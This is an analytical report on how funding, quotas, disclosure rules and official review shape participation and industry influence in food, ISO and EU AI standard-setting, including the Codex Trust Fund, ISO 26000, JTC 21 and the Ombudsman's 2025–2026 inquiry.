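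The best evidence on attendance comes from FAO, which analysed Codex meetings from 2000 to 2008. In committees on general subjects, such as hygiene and labelling, the attendance rate of developing countries rose from 17% in 2000–2003 to between 25% and 27% in 2006–2008. The rate for industrialised countries stayed between 60% and 70%. If Codex had become more important to everyone, attendance by industrialised countries should have risen too, so the comparison supports the view that the Codex Trust Fund helped developing countries attend.

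Trade law may also have affected participation. Klotz found that an average of 74 states a year took part in Codex before the WTO agreements came into force in 1995, and 144 afterwards. The SPS Agreement also let the least developed countries wait until 2000 to apply most of its rules. Some of them may therefore have had new reasons to attend shortly before the fund began to pay for their flights.

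Evaluators reviewed the first fund between June 2014 and February 2015 (WHO, 2025) and concluded that it had substantially increased participation (*Public health round-up*, 2015). This is a reasonable reading of the attendance figures, though the fund mostly helped with the larger meetings. Working groups that meet separately from their committees work out much of the wording of standards. In 2008, fewer than 10% of developing countries attended the average group of this kind, compared with 30% to 45% of industrialised countries.

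The fund didn't make delegations equal in size either. FAO found that most West African countries sent two people to a meeting, one paid for by the government and one by the fund. Klotz found that the gap between large and small delegations grew considerably after 1995. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* notes that low-income countries also remained scarce in the nutrition committee.

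### From attendance to proposals

Some developing countries later started new work. FAO's examples include Ghana, which in 2008 proposed revising the Codex guidelines on supplementary foods for older babies and young children. Codex adopted the revision in 2013. Ghana had received travel money from the fund, so this is probably the clearest case of the fund leading to a Codex text. But Ghana might have made the proposal without help, since it had a well-run national Codex office and often sent three to five delegates, more than most of its neighbours.

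Paraguay started work at Codex on a sweetener from the stevia plant, which is native to the country, and Codex adopted limits for such sweeteners in 2011. Large food and drink companies also wanted international approval for stevia. The case therefore shows that a small country can put a subject on the agenda, but it is weaker evidence on whether a small country can get a text adopted when powerful companies oppose it.

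Countries told FAO that committees ignored their written comments when nobody was there to defend them, although FAO thought some of these countries were simply disappointed that others had rejected their views. A travel grant solves this problem only if the delegate knows the issues under discussion. FAO also reported that many governments rotated the officials they sent and that others lost trained staff to better jobs, so a country could send an inexperienced delegate every year.

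It is harder to tell whether countries kept attending after their support ended. Latin America, where support was falling, gives a rough indication. The share of its countries at the Commission's annual session rose from 58% in 2006 to 61% in 2007 and 67% in 2008, then fell to 58% in 2009. Attendance did not collapse, but some countries may have stopped coming while others started, which these regional figures would not show.

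The Commission's session is also the easiest for a government to justify. At committee and task force meetings between September 2007 and May 2008, attendance by the region's countries ranged from 6% to 39%. Twelve countries went to a meeting on fresh fruit and vegetables in Mexico, and four to one on milk products in New Zealand. Distance cannot explain all of the difference, since twelve also went to a meeting on food hygiene in India. Governments seem to travel for subjects they care about, which suggests a fund should let them choose their meetings.

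### Paying for national offices instead

A second Codex Trust Fund began in January 2016. Its manager, Catherine Mulholland, said the first had spurred participation and the next step was to remove barriers within countries, such as weak national Codex offices and a lack of political support. FAO and WHO planned to run the fund until 2027 and sought $3.3 million a year, more than twice the first fund's average annual income. Countries could apply for up to three years of support.

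Some Latin American delegations had argued for the opposite in 2008, wanting the fund to pay for attendance and leave training to others. Both positions have merit, since a delegate achieves little without a national position and a well-prepared office may achieve little if it cannot afford a flight. Investment in national offices also may not last. In FAO's earlier projects, some offices met all their objectives but deteriorated after the project ended because governments changed or stopped paying for them.

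Ghana, Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Senegal were the first countries to receive support from the second Codex Trust Fund. According to Food Safety News' *Codex Trust Fund applications open for third round* (2018), the fund helped them create a website and a procedural manual, train the members of their national Codex committees and turn Codex standards into national law. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* reports that the fund eventually started 43 projects in 62 countries, and credits them with more proposals, national positions and data from low- and middle-income countries. This assessment comes from the organisation that benefits from the fund and includes no comparison with similar countries that received no support.

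Senegal is an encouraging case because it was leading an electronic working group in 2026, years after its first project would have ended. Leading a group is a much better sign of capacity than attending meetings, although one country cannot establish a pattern. The Codex Alimentarius Commission reports that the fund also helped the Maldives adopt its first Food Safety Act, which may protect people there without changing any international standard.

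The second fund ran short of donations before it was due to end. By September 2025 no new projects could start and several existing ones had paused, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). In November the Codex Executive Committee acknowledged that the fund was closing for lack of money. It recommended that members consider other ways to support eligible countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*.

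The Standards and Trade Development Facility, a partnership of international organisations that pays for food safety and plant and animal health projects, was one candidate to replace a fund designed specifically for national Codex institutions, but FAO told its members that it could not do so (STDF 2026). IBFAN, which campaigns on baby food, wants the Codex manual to require public funding (*Global Trade*, 2025). Such a rule would not oblige any government to pay, but a small levy on members, scaled to their income, would at least end the fund's reliance on repeated appeals to a few donors.

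### Pairing rich and poor countries in ISO

ISO's main alternative to a travel fund is twinning, in which an experienced national body shares a task with one from a developing country. The two can run a committee's secretariat together, or their experts can lead a working group as convenor and co-convenor. An experienced body can also help a new P-member follow a committee, consult people at home and prepare its votes. The partners sign a time-limited agreement, and the experienced one normally keeps final responsibility.

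Twinning a junior standards body with a richer, more senior one should teach things that a training course cannot. A junior partner who helps to sort 400 comments learns which objections are serious, how a chair finds a compromise and when a draft is ready for a vote. But the junior partner may also come to depend on the senior one. If both bodies take the same view on every draft because the richer one prepares the papers, twinning has increased the number of participating countries without adding an independent opinion.

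Since 2005, ISO has adopted an action plan for developing countries about every five years. The plans include twinning, training, travel grants and regional cooperation, and aid agencies pay for much of this work. Counts of workshops and twinned posts measure only effort. A better test of twinning would be whether the junior partner later ran a secretariat on its own, or proposed changes that its senior partner opposed.

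Two decades after the first plan, the typical low-income country still took part in very few committees. The gap might have been wider without the plans, but they have not closed it. In the IEC, too, most of the growth in voting came from emerging economies, whose companies could supply experts. Aid programmes can pay for travel and mentoring far more easily than they can create such companies.

### ISO 26000 and its six kinds of expert

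ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility, was ISO's most ambitious attempt to balance a committee. It deals with human rights, working conditions, the environment and the treatment of consumers. Trade unions and campaigners doubted that an organisation best known for engineering standards should write about such things, so ISO changed the usual rules for a working group. Each country could appoint up to six experts, one from each of these categories:

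- industry
- government
- labour
- consumers
- non-governmental organisations
- service, support, research and others

The Brazilian and Swedish national bodies ran the group together, and ISO also paired developing and developed countries in other leading posts. A separate trust fund collected donations to bring people from developing countries and poorly funded groups to the meetings. Pairing gave a developing country the most visible post, but the chair, Jorge Cajazeira, still came from industry, as he worked for a Brazilian pulp and paper company. Balancing interests therefore needs separate rules from those used to balance countries.

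By 2010 the group had about 450 experts from 99 countries and some 40 international organisations, making it far larger and more diverse than ordinary working groups. The categories were still unequal, because unions and consumer groups had trouble filling all their places. The sixth category was also very broad, combining university researchers with consultants who could hope to sell advice on the finished standard. Such consultants were very prominent in ISO's environmental committee.

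Experts also sent in roughly 25,000 comments over the life of the project. It is more useful to know whose comments the drafters accepted than who sent the most, and this can be checked in ISO's comment sheets, which list each proposed change and the drafters' response. But an acceptance rate counts a corrected comma the same as a new paragraph on child labour, so a group that asks only for small changes can have a high rate and still influence the standard less than a group that wins one important argument out of 50.

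The clearest effects on the text came from outside the six categories. In March 2005, before the first meeting, ISO signed an agreement with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. ISO promised that the standard would be consistent with the ILO's labour standards and gave the agency a special role in reviewing drafts on labour matters. This agreement protected unions more than a sixth of the seats could have, because it prevented a majority from overturning some of their most important positions.

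In November 2009 John Ruggie, the UN secretary-general's special representative on business and human rights, warned the working group in writing that its draft relied on a company's "sphere of influence" in a way that conflicted with UN policy. He thought a company should answer for the harm it causes or contributes to, not for everything it has the power to affect. The text published later matches his position, stating that the ability to influence others does not by itself create a responsibility to do so. But companies also had reason to welcome a narrower responsibility, so Ruggie may have met little resistance.

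In the final vote in September 2010, 66 P-members supported the standard, five opposed it, including the United States and India, and 11 abstained. Excluding abstentions, 93% voted in favor, well above the two-thirds that ISO requires. That level of agreement is impressive for a text on human rights, but it took longer than planned. The group first met in March 2005 and expected to finish in 2008, but ISO didn't publish the standard until November 2010.

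ISO 26000 is also unusual in offering guidance without requirements and in stating that certification against it would misrepresent its purpose. A company can therefore say that it uses ISO 26000 without anyone having checked. ISO's management board ruled out a certifiable standard in June 2004, before the six groups had met, which weakens the claim critics sometimes make that this lack of checking resulted from including every group.

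The decision probably still helped the group to agree. A union and an employer can both accept that companies "should" respect collective bargaining when no auditor will judge whether a factory has done so. If the text had carried certificates or legal consequences, each would have had more reason to fight over the wording. Denmark's national body showed that the ideas could be turned into requirements when it published a certifiable standard based on ISO 26000 in 2011. But it needed agreement in only one country, where employers and unions were used to bargaining with each other.

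ISO 26000 is good evidence that reserved categories, shared leadership and travel funding can bring in participants who would otherwise be absent. It is weaker evidence that these measures would do so in a committee like JTC 21, whose standards companies will use to show that they have obeyed the law.

### EU grants for public-interest groups

The EU pays for participation more reliably than the donors to Codex did. Its 2012 regulation on standardisation allows it to fund European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The European Commission reports their average annual grants, which cover all their standards work, not just AI.

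| Organisation | Interest | Average grant a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operations |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but takes little part in technical discussions |
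| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

Funding to widen participation totals about €4.2 million a year, and 39% of it goes to SBS, which represents small businesses. This share is defensible, since a small software company has as much trouble following a committee as a charity does, and may suffer more from a costly test. But small companies and consumers often want different things, so they should not be counted as one public-interest side.

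If one full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover every European standard that affects workers. ETUC's former representative estimated that following one standard takes two to ten hours a month. At that rate, following all 35 of JTC 21's unfinished documents would take 70 to 350 hours a month, or up to about two full-time people. ETUC therefore has to choose which standards to follow, unlike a multinational with one product to defend.

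The grants appear to improve attendance. A 2025 European Commission evaluation found that they cover most of the four organisations' participation costs, and that the organisations' technical work has increased along with the funding. ANEC and ETUC would probably not have experts in so many groups without this money. The Commission was evaluating its own grants, but the leading posts in JTC 21 are documented.

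The task group on inclusiveness is one contribution that funding made possible. SBS and ETUC proposed it, and JTC 21 created it in January 2023. Its newsletter had about 500 subscribers by late 2025. The newsletter helps people take part, but its readership doesn't show that the group has changed any requirement in a standard.

The main evidence that SBS's leadership of the working group affected the text is that the group wrote EN 18286 instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. A convenor from a large technology company might have steered the discussion elsewhere, but the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 probably mattered more, because no convenor could have given that standard legal effect against the Commission's wishes.

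The four organisations still report several obstacles. Projects take too long and cost too much to follow, too few people know how standardisation works, and the governance of European and national standards bodies gives the organisations limited power. They also find it hard to contribute to international standards, where much of the European text originates. They believe that patchy participation by similar groups at national level weakens their position in Brussels.

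This last complaint points to a flaw in how the grants are designed. The EU funds organisations at European level, but national bodies hold the votes, and their AI committees include few people from civil society. Funding one consumer expert and one union expert on each of ten national committees would cost about €1 million a year if each expert worked half-time at the rate assumed above. These experts would take part where countries decide how to vote, and a company with staff in several national bodies would meet someone with a different view in each.

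### Capping one interest's share

Many American standards bodies use quotas to balance their committees. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves the procedures of organisations that write standards, but writes none itself. Its rules divide a committee's voting members into interest categories, typically producers, users and a "general interest" group that includes academics and consultants. For safety standards, the usual limit is one-third of the members from any one category, while for other standards no category should have a majority. ASTM International has a similar rule, under which voting producers cannot outnumber all other voters combined.

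The one-third limit makes sense because committees commonly need a two-thirds majority to approve a standard. In a committee of 30, producers can hold at most 10 seats, so they cannot pass a standard by themselves. If all 10 vote against a draft and the other 20 support it, it passes with 66.7%. But if one of the 20 abstains, support falls to 19 out of 29, or 65.5%, and the draft fails. A producers' bloc at the limit can therefore stop a standard unless every other member votes for it.

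Unlike grants, quotas restrain the strong party without needing donors, but they depend on how members are classified. Suppose the same committee has 10 manufacturers, eight distributors who earn most of their income from those manufacturers, and four consultants who work for them. The distributors count as users and the consultants as general interest, so the committee is within its limits. Yet 22 of the 30 members (73%) depend on the manufacturers' success, enough to approve a standard. Large technology companies are also hard to classify. One company may build AI systems, buy them and sell the computing power they run on, so it could plausibly ask to join as a producer or as a user.

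A quota on seats does not control what a committee's leaders do between meetings. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, was worried about a new competitor called Hydrolevel. A McDonnell & Miller executive who was vice-chair of the relevant subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers helped to draft a question about the society's boiler code, and the subcommittee's chair wrote the answer. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the answer to suggest that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

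A company can also wait for a stage that the quota does not cover. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the electrical code that most American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved plastic as an alternative to steel for conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. The proposal then went to the association's annual meeting, where any member could vote. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies signed up 230 new members and paid for them to attend. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents and an executive's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote.

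The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Allied had recruited far more than four of the voters, so the code would almost certainly have been different without them. Few cases in any standards body show influence so plainly. It is less certain whether the public lost, because plastic conduit can give off toxic fumes when it burns. The steel makers made this argument, but they did not trust it to persuade the members who would have come anyway.

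The association's board found that Allied had got round the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand. The plastic conduit's maker sued and won $3.8 million, which the court trebled, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1988. Competition law can therefore discourage a company from packing a meeting, but mainly when the victim is a rival that can prove lost sales. A tenant whose wiring is slightly more expensive or slightly less safe has no comparable claim.

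## Disclosure, conflict-of-interest rules and official review: what has worked

Disclosure, conflict-of-interest rules and official review are meant to limit what an interested party can do unseen, without changing who sits on a committee as grants and quotas do. FAO and WHO ask the scientists who advise Codex about their ties to industry, and Codex publishes the names of the people at its meetings. In the EU, a harmonised standard gains legal effect only after the European Commission has checked it.

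### Screening the scientists behind the food limits

The scientists on FAO and WHO's expert panels for pesticide residues and food additives, whose advice Codex relies on, serve as individuals, not as representatives of an employer or a government. Before a meeting, each candidate fills in a WHO form about jobs, consulting fees and research grants over the past four years, and about current investments and patents. The form also covers posts, paid or unpaid, in which the candidate might have to defend a position on the subject. WHO staff can then admit the person and disclose the interest, keep them out of part of the discussion, or exclude them entirely. WHO publishes the candidates' names and short biographies beforehand so that outsiders can object.

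Delegates to the Codex committees face no comparable check, and nobody at Codex rules on whether a company employee in a national delegation has a conflict of interest. A panel member has to answer a factual question, such as how much of a chemical a person can safely eat every day, while a delegate defends a national position and an observer openly speaks for its members. This difference justifies the looser rule for observers. It is a less convincing justification for company employees in national delegations, because the other delegations hear the company's view as a government's.

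### Glyphosate and aspartame

In March 2015 WHO's cancer research agency, IARC, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the FAO and WHO pesticide panel concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through diet. It announced this two days before EU governments were due to discuss renewing glyphosate's approval.

Critics pointed to the two scientists who had led the panel's meeting. The chair, Alan Boobis of Imperial College London, was vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food and chemical companies help to fund. The co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of an affiliated institute. According to documents obtained by the campaign group US Right to Know, in 2012 the ILSI group received $500,000 from Monsanto, the best-known maker of glyphosate, and $528,500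 from CropLife International. Boobis replied that his ILSI posts were unpaid and that he held them as a public-sector scientist. FAO and WHO stood by the panel. All its members had declared their interests, and the secretariat had found no conflict.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because the form covers unpaid posts but an official still has to judge whether a trustee of a company-funded institute is likely to favour the companies. A stricter official could have excluded both men on the same information. IARC may let a scientist with a conflict attend as an "invited specialist", who answers questions but does not help to write the conclusions. Its glyphosate meeting also drew criticism, because one such specialist later worked as a paid consultant for law firms suing Monsanto, and no form can reveal a contract signed after the meeting.

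The chairs probably did not decide the result. IARC had asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, while the panel asked whether the amounts in food are likely to. The panel also read unpublished company studies, which IARC does not use. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), working with different people, had reached a similar conclusion to the panel's in November 2015. But EFSA had relied on many of the same company studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence that glyphosate is safe than that the chairs did not decide the result.

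People who doubted the glyphosate studies needed to see them, which a declaration of interests did not let them do. In March 2019 the EU's General Court overturned EFSA's refusals to release parts of the studies. A new EU law, in force for applications since March 2021, requires EFSA to publish most of the data companies submit, so independent toxicologists can now check such work without first winning a lawsuit.

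The dispute over aspartame, an artificial sweetener, was similar. In July 2023 IARC classified it as "possibly carcinogenic", while the FAO and WHO additives panel kept its acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would reach that limit with nine to 14 cans of diet drink a day, at 200 to 300 milligrams a can. Campaigners again found links between panel members and ILSI. This time WHO released both conclusions at the same time and explained how they fitted together, which probably prevented some of the confusion of 2016. But seven years after the glyphosate dispute, WHO and its critics still disagreed about whether such links should disqualify a scientist.

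### What outsiders can see

Codex and the European committee on AI disclose very different amounts about their work.

| | Codex committees | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of participants | Published with each session's report | On a members' platform |
| Their employers | Usually published | Missing from the platform's member list |
| Record of meetings | Published report | Minutes for members only |
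| Drafts | Published | Open to the public at the enquiry stage, through national bodies |
| Finished text | Free to download | National bodies sell it |

The Codex participant lists made the attendance studies possible. They have not visibly changed who attends, since industry's share of the nutrition committee was about as high in the 2010s as around 1990. But they let both sides argue about the same facts, whereas nobody outside JTC 21 can establish whether industry has a majority there.

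CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. Under their code of conduct, which leaders present at the start of each meeting, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes should not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. The European Commission cited data protection and copyright as the reasons for keeping the minutes and member lists from the public. It added that anyone interested could ask to take part through their national body.

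Copyright is a weak reason to withhold a list of names, and data protection has not stopped Codex from naming delegates and their employers. A better reason is that engineers may speak more freely, and depart from their employer's line, if nobody can quote them. But JTC 21 could protect discussion without hiding who attended, as Codex does, by seldom attributing views to named delegations in its reports.

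CEN and CENELEC have made some effort to inform the public about the AI work through the inclusiveness newsletter, a website for JTC 21 and a LinkedIn group. Readers can learn from these what the committee is working on, but not whose proposals it has accepted.

### Two rulings on standards as law

In 2005 James Elliott Construction put up a building in Ireland using crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The building cracked, and the repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued, and the case raised the question of whether the rock had met EN 13242, a harmonised standard for such materials. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court had the power to interpret a text written by a private organisation.

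In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction to interpret harmonised standards. Its main reason was that these standards are part of EU law (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The Court also relied on the Commission's role in requesting and monitoring standards and in publishing the references that give them legal effect. The judgment therefore strengthened the argument that the Commission is accountable for the standards that private committees write.

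If the standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org of California and Right to Know of Dublin, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

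The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses. National bodies can still sell them, though the Commission must disclose them on request.

The ruling also did little to make the drafting more transparent. The European Commission argues that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the duty to disclose does not cover drafts, experts' contributions, agendas or minutes. It also argues that releasing these papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so the Commission must refuse requests for them unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

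This is a fair reading of a case about four finished standards, but it gives citizens a right to read a standard only when disclosure can no longer affect the text. They can comment during the public enquiry, but without the earlier drafts they cannot tell who added a clause or what it replaced.

The ruling also interrupted the supply of international texts. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, reports that the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024, and that the two organisations were in litigation with the Commission. While this lasts, companies cannot easily bring a text from SC 42 into European law by having CEN and CENELEC adopt it unchanged. Europe may also lose good international test methods, and European companies may have to follow two standards instead of one.

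### The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used both rulings in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that rules with legal effect should follow the same principles of openness and accountability as other EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and to make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

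Before complaining, Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission for the affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. In August 2025 the Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet five officials in one of its units can open JTC 21's folders on the members' platform, where minutes appear after each meeting. EU law on access to documents covers what an institution holds. Corporate Europe Observatory did not request the internal review available to it, which left unsettled whether an institution holds a file that it can read on someone else's platform.

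The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a request to inspect documents, including the results of any interim review of the drafts. She was particularly concerned about the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

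In its reply of February 2026, the Commission went much further, accepting responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the process and for checking the final drafts, though it still left the technical content to CEN and CENELEC. Much of what outsiders know about the Commission's checks on AI standards comes from this reply, so the inquiry had improved disclosure before it reached any decision.

One question was whether JTC 21 should follow rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy. The Commission objected that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that in JTC 21 this requirement would exclude people from companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The Commission also said it would have to assess how publishing membership and documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business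 model.

The first objection holds against a complete ban but is weak against most of what the complainant wanted. The Commission's 2016 rules for expert groups distinguish between people appointed as independent individuals, who have to avoid conflicts, and organisations that openly represent an interest. Companies can take part in the second category if they sign up to the EU's register of lobbyists, and their membership is public. Under a similar rule for JTC 21, a Microsoft engineer could still take part but would be publicly identified as working for Microsoft. The objection about the business model has some force against publishing drafts, because people might not buy a standard if they could read a nearly final version for free, but little against publishing a list of names.

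On 30 April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission again, in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the Court of Justice had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

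In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

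The Ombudsman's decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or free of industry influence. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the decision is too recent to have changed the committee's practice. However, the Commission's request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and societal groups take part. The Commission could ask for a count of experts by type of employer in the same report and publish the count.

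### How the Commission checks a draft

The Commission review that the Ombudsman called meaningful begins while experts are still drafting the standards. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees how the AI Act is applied. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or take part in the drafting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, went to the Commission with a revised scope in December 2025, before the public enquiry.

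The Commission has relied on outside consultants to assess standards for many products other than AI. According to the Commission, the consultants often found problems late, which led to rejections or further revisions. For AI, it uses its own staff, with help from its Joint Research Centre, but keeps the checklist it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the consultants. Under this checklist, a standard must fit EU law and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. It should address a product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources, and should not contain interpretations of the law.

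In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the draft AI standards. The main problems they found were in how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and how the drafters had divided up the subject. These problems affect how much a standard requires of companies, though they sound editorial. For example, a gap between two standards may leave a risk that neither covers.

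Two of the criteria conflict, because any figure that makes the AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy testable is an interpretation of the law. A committee could leave out the figure and fail the clarity criterion, or include one and face the objection that it had decided a political question. The checklist cannot be used to decide how much accuracy the public should get, though the Commission has said it will also assess whether the standards guarantee a level of protection.

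The same AI Office unit advises the drafters and helps to judge their work. This lets it catch mistakes early, but officials may find it hard to reject a draft they have been guiding for two years. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a Standardisation Scrutiny Board within the Commission to replace the outside consultants. Such a board would be more useful if its members had taken no part in drafting the standards they judged.

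If the Commission cites a weak standard, member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Elected politicians therefore have a say even after a standard is cited, but they need someone to read the technical text closely enough to notice the weakness.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 failed the test

The Commission's assessment of ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence that Commission review can affect what becomes law. The Commission objected to the standard's focus on risk to the organisation and found that its overall objective differed from that of the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires.

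Suppose that a recruitment system wrongly rejects 300 disabled applicants a year. The company that sells it expects to pay €20,000 a year in settlements, and fixing it would cost €150,000. If the company considers only its own losses, it has little reason to fix the system, because the repair would take more than seven years to pay for itself. The AI Act starts from the harm to the applicants, which is the same even if few of them sue.

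The contrast is less stark in the text of ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society. But the standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, as part of a system for meeting its own objectives. Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, including procedures for testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. A company could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still lack something the law requires.

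The European replacement has a narrower purpose. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) gives the title of the October 2025 draft as "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The Commission's power to refuse a text is strong when companies want the legal presumption, but it works slowly, and a deadline makes it harder to use.

### Should officials write the standards?

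Refusing a draft standard does not by itself improve it. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to take charge of drafting standards that involve disputed values. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they propose two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI, would keep standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over standards where the interests of affected people conflict with the provider's, or where protecting those people causes serious political disagreement. It would issue these as "common specifications".

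Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests, and that the present process allows too little public scrutiny. Their distinction between standards that need public debate and those that don't is sensible in principle, since people can negotiate the shape of a plug without such debate but not how much discrimination a hiring system may produce. However, many AI standards involve both kinds of question. A standard on bias has to define how to measure it, which requires statisticians, and set an acceptable level, which requires someone with political authority. Yeung and Shaw call for further work on who would sort the standards and by what criteria.

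The AI Act already lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a fallback. Under the 2024 text reproduced by Better Regulation, it may do so if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights or do not meet the request. There must also be no suitable standard cited or expected soon. Common specifications give companies the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. Providers that do not follow them must justify their own solution as at least equivalent, so the Commission would be writing something close to a binding rule.

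One objection to official drafting is that it can be slow. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices required common specifications for products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers and coloured contact lenses. They were due by May 2020, but the Commission did not adopt them until December 2022. But independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI in a little over nine months, between September 2024 and July 2025. It was about ten weeks late, a shorter delay than JTC 21's. The code is shorter and more general than a set of test methods, though, so it is only a rough guide to how long the Commission would need for technical standards.

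Expertise is a more serious problem. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, attributes the present system's success to technical expertise and a clear division between making laws and making standards. A dozen officials can review drafts but probably could not write and maintain dozens without help from companies. The Commission would then have to decide whom to consult. Kommerskollegium notes that the rules do not make clear who would take part in writing common specifications, or whether the process would be as open and inclusive as the one for harmonised standards. It would prefer to reserve common specifications for exceptional cases and define the procedure first.

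Official drafting could also shift lobbying from the standards committees to the Commission. The Commission wants to help European AI companies grow as well as protect people's rights, and it may soften a requirement for reasons of industrial policy. While the code of practice was being drafted, campaigners complained that the makers of AI models had their own workshops with the drafters. But nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and the drafters published three drafts before the final version. Outsiders could compare those drafts and look for changes that companies had asked for, which they cannot do with most of JTC 21's work.

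In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish and to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. This sequence is defensible because a credible threat that the Commission will write the text may be enough to improve the committee's draft. The threat is credible only if someone has begun to prepare an alternative. On the most disputed subjects, such as bias, the Commission could decide in public what level of protection it expects and leave JTC 21 to work out how to measure it.

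## What the food and ISO record predicts for AI safety and evaluation standards

An evaluation standard is an agreed method for testing an AI system and reporting the result. If AI companies choose the method, they gain some control over what regulators and customers learn about their products, as the makers of cigarettes and televisions did. People who expect this to happen usually argue from precedent:

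1. The parties with the most at stake and the most resources dominate attendance.
2. Attendance and control of drafting shape the text.
3. Committees write AI standards under similar rules.
4. AI companies have a larger lead over outsiders in knowledge and money than companies had in earlier fields.
5. AI safety standards will therefore lean towards what the leading companies already do.

The conclusion does not amount to a charge of capture, because the leading companies' practice may be the best available.

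### How well the premises hold

The claim about attendance has the most support. Industry supplied about two-fifths of the participants in Codex's nutrition committee, and corporations and consultancies probably hold around half the seats in JTC 21. The best objection is that the companies that must follow a standard are not always those with the most to gain from it. In ISO's environmental committee, consultants, certifiers and standards-body staff together outnumbered industry. AI evaluators and auditors also gain from standards that require outside tests, while developers may prefer to test their own models, so the commercial participants in a committee could disagree about whether to require outside tests.

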